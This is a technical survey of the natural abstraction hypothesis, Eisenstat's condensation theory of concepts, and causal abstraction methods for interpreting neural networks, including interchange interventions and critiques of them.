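Harwood looks for pairs of systems that fail to share an abstraction and guesses how a defender of the hypothesis would explain each failure away. Suppose two systems have the same goals and explore the same world, one through a colour camera and the other through a black-and-white one. Only the first acquires a concept of blue. A defender would attribute the difference to the cameras. Harwood accepts this, but suspects that one could remove any abstraction by changing a system's senses. Surroundings matter as well, since someone on an isolated island who has never come across a laptop has no concept of one.

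The next case is a game on a board of six by six squares, each black or white. The player moves a cursor one square at a time and can flip the colour of the square under it. At the end, the player scores a point for every black square in the top half and every white square in the bottom half, and the board resets to a random pattern. A program can play perfectly with 72 rules, one for each square in each colour. If training penalizes long programs, it will probably produce a program with four rules that sorts the squares into "top half" and "bottom half". Whether the system has these concepts therefore depends on how strongly training favours short programs.

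Harwood then keeps that pressure but gives two systems different goals. System A plays for the original score, while System B gets a point for every white square on the outer rim and every black square in the inner four-by-four block. Both have the same senses, board and limits on program length. Harwood has not run the experiment, but expects A to divide the board into halves and B to divide it into rim and centre.

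The game doesn't contradict the theorems about natural latents. If the starting colours are independent, no group of squares carries information about the others, so the only natural latent is a constant and the theory predicts no shared concept. A needs the category "top half" to act, whereas the definition of a natural latent concerns prediction. The example does count against the idea that everyday concepts are all natural latents or combinations of them, because a mind may need some categories only for its own purposes.

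Honeybees signal the location of flowers by dancing, and Harwood credits them with a concept of the dance that means "flowers 40 metres away". A defender could point out that people have learned to read the dance. Harwood replies that this took years of study by people who specifically wanted to understand bees, and that convergence isn't natural if one party has to set out to learn the other's concepts. A reader of the post suggested that distance is a natural abstraction but the 40-metre mark is not, since it is only the approximate distance at which one subspecies switches dances.

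If the hypothesis requires similar senses, environments, pressures and goals, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems have identical concepts. Harwood suggests ways to rescue the hypothesis. One, from Alex Altair, is to show that small changes to a goal cause only small changes in a system's abstractions, so that only a very strange goal leads to very strange concepts. Another is to prove that an agent can't beat a random strategy at achieving its goals unless those goals can be stated in terms of natural abstractions. Harwood knew of no work that had done either.

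### What an observer can measure

The objection should be hardest to defend for a gas. The 2025 update of *The Plan* claims that a gas's energy, particle count and volume summarize everything that can actually be used to predict it after a relatively short time, whether the observer is a human, a superintelligence or an alien.

Soto (2024) had already questioned this in *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, a published conversation with Wentworth about an agent that cares only about the position of one particular molecule. Knowing the pressure doesn't help locate that molecule, so pressure seems useless to this agent. Wentworth answered that agents cannot freely choose what to keep track of. As in Soares's box of gas, an agent without extremely precise measurements can predict the molecule's later position no better than it could from pressure, volume and temperature. Soto concluded,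 and Wentworth agreed, that the right summary depends on what an observer can measure, and that an observer with different senses might have a different summary.

The definition of a natural latent leads to the same conclusion. Let X1 be the exact state of an isolated gas at one moment and X2 its exact state later. In classical mechanics each state determines the other, so the natural latent is the entire state. It reduces to a few numbers only if X1 and X2 are instead measurements of limited precision.

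This concession barely weakens Wentworth's argument in the case of a gas. A molecule in ordinary air travels roughly 200 times its own diameter between collisions, so each collision multiplies a small error in its predicted path by about that much. To follow the molecule through ten collisions, which take about a billionth of a second, an observer would need starting measurements more than 10²⁰ times as precise as the prediction. No realistic observer comes close to that precision, whatever its senses. Nobody has shown that a similar limit applies to observers of trees or windows.

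### Coarse-graining

In 2026, critics extended the objection to the relation between thermodynamics and the mechanics of molecules, the textbook case of one theory reducing to another. Boltzmann's definition of entropy counts the microscopic states compatible with a macroscopic one. Because positions and velocities vary continuously, there are infinitely many states, so physicists divide the range of possibilities into cells and count those instead, a procedure called *coarse-graining*. The laws governing the molecules don't specify which cells to use. Yet only the coarse-grained entropy rises, since entropy calculated from the exact probability distribution never changes. The critics infer that macroscopic variables depend partly on the physicist's choices, and that a different observer could choose differently.

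Some of these choices are harmless. If we halve the size of the cells for each of N molecules, every molecule has twice as many cells available, which adds N bits to the entropy of every macroscopic state and leaves the differences between states unchanged. The choice of which macroscopic quantities to track matters more. The definition of a natural latent narrows this choice, because few quantities make separate parts of a gas independent and can also be measured from each part. But the definition applies only after someone has chosen the observables and their precision, and that choice still depends on the observer.

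Critics also point out that temperature corresponds to no single microscopic property. In a dilute gas it reflects the average kinetic energy of the molecules, but radiation has a temperature too and contains no molecules. Temperature can still be a natural latent when its physical basis differs in this way. If the air and the radiation in an oven are in equilibrium, either one reveals the temperature, and they share no other information.

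The broadest form of the objection is that physics is a patchwork of theories for different scales, which don't merge smoothly. For example, wave optics should turn into ray optics as the wavelength shrinks towards zero. But where rays focus, ray optics predicts infinite brightness, and physicists need ideas from both theories to describe the fringes that appear. The critics suggest that a system trained only on quantum simulations, or only on cosmological data, might form concepts that don't fit together with human ones. Training on all these kinds of data might bring the concepts together, but the critics reply that people would still have chosen what to record and built the instruments, such as cameras that capture only visible light. They present incompatible concepts as a possibility and give no example of two systems whose concepts failed to translate.

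### Why capable agents might converge anyway

Wentworth replied to Harwood that to form the same abstractions, systems need mostly the same environment, but not similar senses, pressures or goals, as long as they become capable enough. Humans can't see infrared or radio waves, yet both became useful concepts as human abilities grew. A reader gave the example of deafblind people who learn to understand speech by touch. Wentworth accepted that the goals must reward general-purpose abilities. In the conversation with Soto, he described a game in which players learn what counts as winning only late in the game. Until then, their best strategy is to gather resources and information and build tools, which requires many abstractions that aren't specific to any one goal.

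In these examples, agents extend what they can observe. The theorems apply once two agents have the same observables and agree about them, but they don't show that capable agents will meet these conditions.

Wentworth also expects each environment to have a specific, discrete set of natural abstractions. A fully general agent could use nearly all of them, and weaker agents would use different parts of the same set. Theorem 1 supports this to some extent, because any two natural latents over the same observables are equivalent. However, it covers only one choice of observables at a time, and there could be a continuous range of choices, each with a slightly different latent. Thermostats already use categories from a continuous range, since one reacts at 19 °C and another at 20 °C. Neither category is a natural latent, though both are functions of the temperature. The quality of a natural latent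 is also a matter of degree, as the example of two nearly equal bits showed.

When Harwood asked whether modelling the world without natural abstractions was practically impossible, Wentworth answered that it was possible but would take far more computation. Simulating everything at the quantum level, for example, would take exponentially more. An agent could also use abstractions that don't match the world, but its predictions would be wrong. Wentworth thinks reasoning has to use natural abstractions to be both correct and computationally efficient. This is plausible for a gas but a conjecture in general. The theorems show that the natural latent is the smallest mediator, which is relevant to how much memory it needs but not to how much computation it takes to find or use.

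Another reply concerns agents that have to predict one another. A reader proposed putting both of Harwood's systems on the same board, where A would have to learn about the rim and the centre to predict B's moves. In a simplified version that makes this exact, an observer sees a finished board on which only A or only B has played, but doesn't know which. The two finished patterns differ in 18 of the 36 squares. If those 18 squares are divided into two groups of nine, either group is enough to identify the player, and someone who knows the player knows the colour of every square. The player's identity is therefore a natural latent, and any latent that makes the two groups independent must determine it.

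Even so, an observer could recognize the two patterns without a concept of a rim. Harwood is also partly right on this reply, because the categories A learns come from B's goal. The reply is more persuasive for human concepts than for those of bees, since an AI system that works among people will need to predict their behavior.

### Electrons and effort

Eliezer Yudkowsky holds an intermediate view. In 2022 he described the thinking of AI systems as "utterly alien on a staggering scale", but his answer to Wentworth's 2024 comparison of their views was more qualified. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI, and he expects some overlap wherever concepts serve only to predict the natural world. He expects less overlap on concepts related to action, and much less on concepts that depend on the thinker's own workings.

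His example of the last kind is "easy to understand". An AI might have no notion of effort and instead classify problems by how well seven categories of methods work on them. Someone in the discussion listed "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as concepts that don't depend on the thinker in this way. Another reader disputed "marriage", because a Catholic priest might say that a couple whose marriage was annulled were never married, while other people would say they were.

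Yudkowsky counts human values and an AI's willingness to accept correction among the concepts that depend heavily on the thinker. An AI could therefore understand physics as humans do and still lack the concepts its designers most need it to have.

About eighteen months later, Wentworth agreed that an AI wouldn't use "easy to understand" internally as people do. But he said it might need the concept "easy for a human to understand" to predict people, and researchers might be able to use that concept. Another participant made the same point about values, saying that a system that predicts people well will probably represent what they want, without necessarily wanting it too. Wentworth added that the first things he would want from a powerful AI are science and engineering, which shouldn't require many concepts of this kind. He has put the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about natural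 abstraction at 10–20%. Yudkowsky guessed that more of their disagreement was about whether current training methods can reliably give an AI any intended goal.

### Agreement about the observables

Much of the dispute is about when the theorems apply. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents already make the same predictions about the observables. Harwood's first two conditions, similar senses and similar environments, are roughly what agents need to meet that assumption. The critics doubt that very different minds will meet it, but Wentworth expects capable minds to meet it for most of what matters.

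Goals can also affect how agents divide the observables, and the division can change the natural latent, as it did with the photographs of two coins. For example, the rim squares of a board might all have one random colour and the inner squares another, chosen independently. B would compare the rim with the centre and find nothing in common, while A would compare the top half with the bottom half and find that they share both colours.

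Pressures and goals also affect which information a mind turns into a concept. On this point, Wentworth and Lorell offer only informal arguments about memory and unreliable inputs. They note that to communicate, even agents with shared concepts must work out which words refer to natural latents over which parts of the world. Soto suspects that capable observers will agree closely enough for Wentworth's plans to work, but has asked for a quantitative argument, which the theorems don't provide.

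## Condensation, a theory of many concepts at once

A natural latent contains what a group of observables all have in common. Real observables often overlap only in part, so a group of them may have no natural latent even though its members share a good deal of information.

Suppose X1 and X2 both contain a bit C, X2 and X3 both contain another bit D, and each of the three observables also contains one bit of private noise. All five bits are fair and independent. X1 and X2 each determine C, so by Theorem 1 any latent that makes them independent must also determine C. For the same reason, any latent that makes X2 and X3 independent must determine D. A mediator for all three must therefore determine both C and D, but X1 gives no information about D.

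Allowing for error doesn't rescue the definition. For any latent Λ,

1 = H(D|X1) ≤ H(Λ|X1) + H(D|Λ) ≤ H(Λ|X1) + I(X2; X3 | Λ),

where the last step is Theorem 1 again. The redundancy and mediation errors add up to at least 1 bit, which is all the information in D.

An exchange in the comments on Wentworth and Lorell's 2023 post raised the problem informally, using donuts from three boxes. In a version that matches the mathematics, the donuts in boxes 1 and 2 have the same glaze, and those in boxes 2 and 3 have the same filling. No single fact about the donuts both explains the two resemblances and shows up in every box.

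The pair (C, D) does satisfy weak redundancy, because any two of the observables determine both bits. With more than two observables, guaranteed translation requires only weak redundancy. As *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* explains, any variables are independent given all but one of them, so Bob could use all but one as his latent, and Alice must be able to compute her latent from those. The pair therefore translates, but only as a whole. The weak conditions give no reason to split the two bits into C and D rather than into C and whether C equals D.

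### One latent for each set of observables

Sam Eisenstat's theory distinguishes C from D. His talk *Concepts, information, and objectivity* (2026) starts from the observations that people learn language from one another and that different neural networks learn representations that partly correspond. He asks what features of the world and of representations make this possible.

*Condensation: a theory of concepts* (Eisenstat, 2025) introduces a latent Y_A for every non-empty set A of observables. Y_A *contributes* to each observable in A. With three observables, there are seven latents. For example, Y12 contributes to X1 and X2, and Y123 contributes to all three. Many of the latents are usually constant and can be ignored. The one strict rule is that the latents contributing to an observable together determine it.

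Many arrangements obey this rule, so Eisenstat scores them. Abram Demski, who has discussed the theory with Eisenstat, explains the score in a review, *Condensation* (Demski, 2025), by imagining an information desk. Visitors bring one or more questions, and a clerk fetches every reference notebook tagged with any of those questions. The score is the total amount of text fetched, and lower is better. Fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations. If each subject's notebook explains the equations, the clerk fetches the explanation twice for a visitor who asks about both subjects. A separate notebook on differential equations, tagged with both subjects, avoids this. The clerk always fetches it along with the fluid mechanics notebook, so the fluid mechanics notebook doesn't need to explain the equations.

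In the theory, the questions are observables and the notebooks are latents. For a set Q of observables, let L_Q be all the latents that contribute to at least one member of Q. The *conditioned score* of Q is

score(Q) = Σ H(Y_A | all latents for larger sets containing A),

where the sum is over the latents in L_Q. The score can't be lower than H(X_Q), the joint entropy of the observables in Q, because the latents in L_Q determine those observables. If the two are equal for every Q, the arrangement is a *perfect condensation*.

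Here are the scores, in bits, for three arrangements of the example. The separate arrangement has Y12 = C, Y23 = D and a latent for each observable's noise. The bundled arrangement puts C and D together in Y123. The unshared arrangement stores each whole observable as its own latent.

| Q | Entropy | Separate | Bundled | Unshared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| X2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
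| X3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| X1, X2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| X1, X3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| X2, X3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| X1, X2, X3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 |

Only the separate arrangement is perfect. The bundled one takes an extra bit to recover X1 alone, because fetching C also fetches D. The unshared one takes 2 extra bits to recover all three observables, because it stores C and D twice.

*Relating almost perfect condensation conditions*, a follow-up from 2026, splits the excess into two parts, neither of which can be negative:

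score(Q) − H(X_Q) = [score(Q) − H(L_Q)] + H(L_Q | X_Q).

The bracket, much like a mediation error, measures dependence between latents that the latents for larger sets don't explain. H(L_Q | X_Q), much like a redundancy error, measures the uncertainty that remains about the latents given the observables in Q. The unshared arrangement's excess comes entirely from the bracket, and the bundled arrangement's excess comes entirely from H(L_Q | X_Q).

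### When two condensations agree

Eisenstat proves that an arrangement is a perfect condensation exactly when it meets two conditions in addition to the basic rule. Each observable must determine every latent that contributes to it, and each latent may depend directly only on latents for larger sets that contain its own set. The separate arrangement meets both conditions because each observable determines its latents (X2, for example, determines C, D and its own noise) and all the latents are independent.

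Some distributions have no perfect condensation. Let X1 and X2 be independent fair coin flips, and let X3 record whether they match. Any two of these variables are independent, so no informative latent could be a function of both, and each observable has to be stored whole. That takes 3 bits, but the joint entropy of all three is only 2 bits because any two determine the third. Demski attributes such failures to negative interaction information, meaning that two variables can become more dependent once a third is known, and says that even approximately perfect condensation is sometimes impossible. The complete state (X1, X2) is an exact weak natural latent in this example, since any two observables determine it, so a weak natural latent can exist without a perfect condensation.

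Two agents can have perfect condensations of the same observables but different individual latents. Suppose all three observables contain a random bit T, and X1 and X2 also contain another, U. Alice uses T as the latent for all three observables (Y123) and U as the latent for X1 and X2 (Y12). Bob also uses T for Y123, but his Y12 records whether T and U are equal. Both condensations are perfect. Neither agent's Y12 alone gives any information about the other's, but combined with T, each determines the other.

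Eisenstat's exact agreement theorem therefore compares collections of latents, each consisting of the latents for a set A and for all larger sets containing A. For any A, Alice's collection and Bob's are functions of each other.

The proof applies Theorem 1 repeatedly. Let Y be Alice's latent for X1, X2 and X3. Bob's latents that contribute to X1 determine X1, which determines Y. His latents that contribute to X2 determine Y for the same reason. In Bob's model, these two collections are independent given the latents they share, which are those that contribute to both X1 and X2. By Theorem 1, the shared latents determine Y. Repeating the argument with X3 shows that Bob's latents that contribute to all three determine Y. The same steps work for sets of any size, and for each of Alice's latents for larger sets.

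### Many observables that each reveal a little

If the conditions hold only approximately, each step of this proof adds an error, so the error bound grows with the number of observables. The proof also relies on single observables to determine the latents, but one roll of a die reveals hardly anything about its bias.

Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents*, give an example in which single observables do fairly well. They draw 36 points from four clusters of roughly the same shape, which form two groups. Their best arrangement has latents for the shape, each group's centre and each cluster's centre. It scores close to the entropy for most sets of points, because a single point indicates its cluster's location fairly accurately. A model that generates all 36 points from one long string of random numbers scores well only on the whole set,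 because every question about a single point requires the entire string.

Eisenstat's approximate theorem deals with information that one model stores in a slightly different place from another. Suppose a coin is flipped 1,000 times, and its bias, rounded to some fixed precision, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. One model assigns the bias to all 1,000 flips, while another assigns it to the first 999 and stores the last flip separately. On any large set of flips, their scores differ by at most the information a single flip can reveal about the bias, which is less than 0.3 bits. But the second model's latent for the full set is empty, so comparing latents set by set would suggest that it has no concept of bias. The theorem avoids this by letting us choose freely which of the other model's latents to compare. A slightly larger collection usually includes the displaced information,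 and the bound on what remains undetermined depends on how far the latents depart from the required independence.

In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat builds on this theorem with a looser definition, *almost perfect condensation*. It limits the number of latents and requires approximate independence. Any sufficiently large group of the observables that a latent contributes to must determine it, but no single observable has to. If both agents' arrangements meet this definition and their latents contribute to clearly different sets of observables, the latents should match one to one. Without that separation, a small number of Bob's latents should still determine each of Alice's. Eisenstat says that such theorems are provable but gives no formal statement or proof, and notes that the definition lacks a good reference.

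His example scales up the problem of C and D. Many dice have unknown biases, and each observation is the sum of two rolls of different dice. No single sum reveals either die's bias, but the sums together reveal all the biases if each die contributes to enough observations. Eisenstat would like less artificial examples.

He also describes cases that don't fit the new definition well. In a random walk, a latent can be the walker's position at a chosen time, and two agents may choose different times. A few of one agent's positions then approximately determine each of the other's, but they don't match one-to-one, and Eisenstat doesn't know whether a better result is possible. Physical systems with similar patterns at every size, such as a magnet near its critical temperature, pose a related difficulty because nothing separates large-scale latents from small-scale ones.

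Low conditioned scores are a stricter requirement than almost perfect condensation. *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* proves that low conditioned scores imply the conditions on independence and on reconstructing the latents, but not the limit on the number of latents. The converse requires a stronger reconstruction condition.

### How natural latents fit into condensation

Gillen and Chiang connect the two theories with four results.

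Any approximate condensation yields a weak natural latent for any group of its observables. This weak natural latent is the bundle of all the latents that contribute to at least two members of the group. If we remove one observable from the group, each of these latents still contributes to another, so the remaining observables nearly determine the bundle. In the opening example, the bundle for all three observables is (C, D).

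A condensation yields a strong natural latent for a group when the latents contributing to the whole group contain nearly everything that any of its members share. The pair X1 and X2 meets this condition, and its natural latent is C. The group of all three observables fails it by 2 bits, because C and D each contribute to only two of them.

In the other direction, any strong natural latent yields a condensation. One assigns the natural latent Λ to the full set, stores each observable as its own latent, and leaves the other latents empty. Because the score counts only what Λ leaves unexplained about each observable,

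score(Q) = H(Λ) + Σ H(Xi|Λ) ≤ H(Λ) + H(X_Q|Λ) + ε_med ≤ H(X_Q) + ε_red + ε_med.

If both errors are at most ε, the score exceeds the entropy by at most 2ε. In the example of the two clerks, the excess for Alice's hidden digit is smaller than this bound, at about 0.046 bits for one copy and about 0.01 bits for both copies together.

The agreement of two exact natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's theorem. No set is larger than the full set, so in this case the collection that the theorem compares contains only the natural latent itself.

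Condensation also depends less on how people group the observables. In the earlier example of two people's photographs of two coins, it finds one latent for each coin if each of the four photographs is a separate observable. It still depends on the initial choice of variables, as natural latents did in the example of the two particles. According to Demski, Eisenstat avoids the word "observable" partly because dividing experience into variables already imposes a conceptual frame. Eisenstat calls them *given variables*, and they can include things that an agent believes in but cannot observe.

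### Demski's assessment and the replies

Demski calls condensation the first thing he has seen that feels like progress towards a general theory of data structures. He likes that it favours representations useful for answering questions. Ordinary compression minimizes only total length and can produce an unreadable mass of digits.

Demski doesn't think condensation solves interpretability. It doesn't account for how much computation is needed, and he finds the tagged notebooks artificial. The results depend on visitors asking several questions at once and on the clerk fetching every notebook with a matching tag. Demski says these assumptions are hard to justify except by the results they make possible. He considered letting the clerk choose notebooks more freely, but then the most efficient arrangement is a separate compressed answer to each question. One could avoid this by also penalizing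 storage, which might lead to a different theory of abstraction.

Demski reports that Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective and prefers to think of concepts as something agents share, with no universally correct way to represent the world. Demski adds that Eisenstat's mathematics doesn't reflect this preference, because it gives conditions under which a set of latents is correct up to relabelling.

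A second version of the theory replaces entropies with the lengths of actual strings, but it handles small observables poorly. *Condensation and relevance* (Demski, 2026) gives the example of a coin that lands heads 99.999% of the time. Recording one flip still takes a whole binary digit, so knowing the bias doesn't shorten the record. Demski considers this a blemish, even though grouping many flips into one observable fixes it. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* describes the same flaw and a remedy that it attributes to Eisenstat, in which the latent for the full set assigns probabilities to the other strings and likely strings take up less than a full digit.

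One reader of Demski's review objected that "perfect" is a misnomer because keeping one notebook per question is always perfect. The unshared arrangement shows that this is true only if visitors ask one question at a time. Another reader asked why the theory should help if different AI systems organize information differently, if proofs about them are out of reach, or if making a system interpretable makes it uncompetitive. The reply was that the agreement theorem is some evidence for common structure, that the theory provides a framework for proofs, and that it derives its structure from a kind of usefulness. The reader then asked how strong this evidence was and described a pattern in mathematical theories for alignment, in which a very general framework needs questionable assumptions to prove its theorems, which makes them easy to misinterpret, and doesn't address how much computation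 is needed. Condensation partly fits this description, since the exact theorem assumes that single observables determine the latents and the score leaves computation out.

The one early attempt to apply the score to neural networks, *Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026), looks for shared concepts in the internal activations of small language models, including GPT-2 small. It uses three methods: a sparse autoencoder, which finds a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time; principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation; and random directions, which serve as a control. Kirchner turned each feature into a yes-or-no concept and assigned it to the word positions it correlated with.

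On artificial data with seven planted concepts, the autoencoder got 86% of the way to the best possible score. It also scored best on the openings of children's stories, followed by PCA and then random directions. But PCA clearly scored best on a task where the shared concept was which of 50 words had reappeared. The autoencoder's features each detected a single word and were active about 2% of the time, so each carried at most 0.14 bits. PCA's features were active about 20% of the time and could carry up to 0.72 bits each. On random passages from the web, none of the methods did noticeably better than storing each word separately, possibly because the observables were word positions.

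These experiments compare ways of finding features and don't test whether good condensations agree. Kirchner calls this the biggest gap in the work and suggests training two autoencoders from different random starting points, then checking whether they assign the same concepts to the same positions.

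## Causal abstraction as a rival foundation

Natural latents and condensation both describe what an observer can predict, but neither covers what happens when someone changes a variable. For example, Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the noisy digit, although she thinks two clerks copied a hidden digit and he thinks X2 is a copy of X1. But if someone overwrites X1 with a 1 before X2 exists, Bob assigns 99% probability to X2 being 1, while Alice assigns 50%.

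Causal abstraction is a theory about changes of this kind. It relates a detailed causal model to a simpler one. The simpler model counts as a valid abstraction if it correctly predicts the result of every change it can describe. Researchers use the theory mainly to check claims about what neural networks compute.

### Intervening and then summarizing

A *structural causal model* consists of variables and, for each variable, a mechanism that computes its value from the values of others. An *intervention* replaces one or more mechanisms with constants and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, overwriting X1 in Bob's model replaces its mechanism with "X1 = 1" and keeps the mechanism that copies X1 to X2.

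Let L be a detailed model and H a simple one. A function τ summarizes each state of L as a state of H, and a function ω translates interventions on L into interventions on H. Write Solve(Lᵢ) for the values that the variables of L take after intervention i. Then H abstracts L if

τ(Solve(Lᵢ)) = Solve(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. In words, intervening on the detailed model and then summarizing gives the same result as summarizing and then intervening on the simple model.

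Total cholesterol is a standard example of a summary that fails. Suppose LDL cholesterol raises the risk of heart disease and HDL cholesterol lowers it. A simple model that contains only their total predicts a single effect on risk when the total rises by 20. In the detailed model, the risk goes up if the extra 20 is LDL and down if it is HDL, so no single prediction is right.

Rubenstein and colleagues (2017) introduced the condition in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* and called a pair of maps that satisfies it an *exact transformation*. They noted that they had no criterion for choosing among a model's exact transformations. Beckers and Halpern (2019), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, found the definition too permissive. According to *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024), part of the problem is that a convenient choice of probabilities can mask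 differences between the two models.

Beckers and Halpern's stricter version, *constructive abstraction*, divides the low-level variables into non-overlapping groups. Each high-level variable corresponds to one group and depends only on that group's values, and any variables left over are ignored. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that an exact transformation guarantees that two models agree under corresponding interventions, but doesn't show where in the detailed model each high-level variable is. Interpretability researchers need this information, which the grouping provides.

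Neural networks don't fit this version well, because a network can spread one concept over many neurons and use the same neurons for other concepts. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) therefore allows interventions that change part of a variable, such as setting a number's tens digit without changing its other digits. For a network, this usually means rewriting a layer's activations in new coordinates with a reversible map, changing one coordinate, and converting back. The 2025 journal version adds the linear representation hypothesis to the notions that the framework makes precise. Under this hypothesis, networks encode concepts along straight directions.

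### Swapping a partial sum

Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z. A researcher suspects that it first computes x + y and then adds z, and has found activations that seem to hold the partial sum. The researcher can test this with an *interchange intervention*, which runs the network on one input but replaces those activations with their values from another input.

The researcher first runs the network on a source input, say (4, 5, 7), and records the suspected activations, which represent 9 if the hypothesis is right. The researcher then runs the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), overwrites the same activations with the recorded ones, and lets the computation continue. In the hypothesized algorithm, the same swap replaces the partial sum 3 with 9, and adding z = 3 gives 12, so the network passes if it also outputs 12.

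Other outputs would suggest other explanations. If the network still outputs 6, the swapped activations probably have no effect on the answer. If it outputs 16, which is the source's total, they may hold the sum of all three numbers. An output of 13 would fit activations that hold either y + z or x + z, so researchers need many swaps to tell such possibilities apart.

*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If x, y and z are single digits, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs of base and source. If the base and source are always the same input, swaps change nothing and IIA equals ordinary accuracy.

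Geiger and colleagues work through a task in which a network receives two pairs of shapes and must output true if both pairs match or neither does, and false otherwise. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. With three possible shapes there are 81 inputs, and so 81³, or 531,441, ways to choose a base input and a separate source input for each intermediate result. They built a network by hand to follow the algorithm and verified in code that the two agree in every case.

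In a trained network, nobody knows in advance which activations to swap. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) uses gradient descent to adjust a rotation of a layer's activations until swaps along chosen coordinates have the effect that the algorithm predicts. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) credits a 2023 paper by Wu and colleagues with scaling this method to large language models.

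### Any network, any algorithm

A rotation is a strong restriction, and the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without it the test loses its meaning. If researchers may use any reversible map within each layer, they can perfectly align a network with any algorithm for the same task, given five assumptions:

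1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. No layer loses information, so the activations in each layer identify the input.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activations that leads to it.
4. The network has room to place the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

These conditions are mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that, if one ignores rounding, the second almost surely holds for untrained transformers, the usual design of language models. The third can fail in theory, though language models seem able to produce all their outputs in practice.

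The adding network shows how the theorem works. Suppose the network computes x + y first, but a researcher wants to show that it starts with y + z. The map needs one coordinate for y + z and spare coordinates that identify the input. A swap then combines y + z from the source with the spare coordinates from the base. Most of these combinations never occur on a real input, so the map can pair each of them with any unused setting of the activations. By the third assumption, some setting leads to the output the researcher needs. For the two inputs above, the map would use a setting that makes the network output 13, so the sum is worked out in the map and the network only outputs it.

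Sutter and colleagues also tested whether gradient descent finds such maps. They trained a small network on a version of the matching task that uses vectors instead of shapes. When the map was a rotation, IIA fell substantially in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the intermediate results were no longer there in a usable form. When the map was a reversible neural network, IIA was close to its maximum in every layer. Maps of this kind also reached over 80% IIA on untrained networks with random weights.

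For one algorithm, which copies the first vector and computes the rest in a single step, IIA stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, roughly what guessing would achieve on a yes-or-no task. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the maps they trained. A perfect map can therefore exist but be hard to find.

The other main experiment used Pythia, a family of open language models, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm records which of the two names is repeated and outputs the other. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet flexible maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size, including those with 31 million and 70 million parameters. The largest model began to learn the task at about training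 step 3,000, but the most flexible map achieved nearly perfect IIA throughout training. Rotations aligned almost perfectly only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's accuracy on the task.

The theorem covers only networks that already solve the task, and shows that IIA can't be used to determine how they solve it. The experiments show that a network can have a high IIA even when it can't solve the task.

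### Attempts to restrict the maps

A natural reply is to require that a map work on inputs it wasn't trained on. Sutter and colleagues found some support for this, since the map they had learned did poorly on test sentences that shared no names with the training sentences. They concluded that generalization should play a crucial role in the analysis. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, also connect the choice of maps to generalization and prediction. They trace the problem to an older debate in philosophy, where "triviality arguments" convinced many that a system doesn't count as running a program merely because its physical states can be mapped to computational states.

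However, requiring an abstraction to generalize is not enough. A commenter on *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* points out that for any abstraction that holds on n inputs, there is another network that behaves identically on those inputs but violates the abstraction on one further input. To rule this out, researchers need assumptions about what networks are like, and the commenter suggests that they think harder about which assumptions to make.

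Others look for restrictions outside the network. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* cites the result of Sutter and colleagues and proposes drawing the candidate algorithms from linguistic theory, such as rules about sounds or sentence structure. This limits the number of hypotheses, but a sufficiently flexible map could still align a network with the wrong one. Other work aims to improve measurement. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) notes that researchers usually reduce the evidence to a single IIA score. It offers a method for diagnosing abstractions and tests it on logic, factual recall and tracking entities in a text.

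The simplest restriction is to go back to linear maps. Sutter, Yao and colleagues argue in a follow-up, *Parasite Features* (2026), that even these can mislead. They imagine a language model with an added neuron that records whether a sentence's subject is masculine or feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. The model also has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map that combines the neuron with this direction makes it look as if the model uses the subject's gender to choose between "is" and "are".

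The same thing can happen in the adding network. Suppose one neuron computes the total, u = x + y + z, in a single step and passes it to the output, while a second neuron, v = x + y − z, has no outgoing connections. Then (u + v)/2 is x + y and (u − v)/2 is z. The base has u = 6 and v = 0, and the source has u = 16 and v = 2. Swapping the first coordinate gives 9 for x + y and keeps 3 for z, so u becomes 12 and the network outputs 12. Every such swap succeeds, so IIA is 100%. Apart from scale, this is the kind of linear map that DAS learns. Yet deleting v would change none of the network's outputs and would make the partial sum impossible to find.

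Sutter, Yao and colleagues report finding parasite features in pretrained models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

Not everyone would call these features spurious. Wu and colleagues, answering a similar criticism in 2024, saw nothing inherently wrong with an intervention that uses directions the network ignores. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit with the same structure as the adding network with the idle neuron, and show that a reversible map turns it into a circuit that does use the intermediate result. In their framework, the two circuits are translations of each other. If a translation preserves everything that matters, there is no fact about which circuit the network contains.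 Otherwise, the theory needs a further condition on maps, and the critics and defenders haven't agreed on one.

### Both levels in one model

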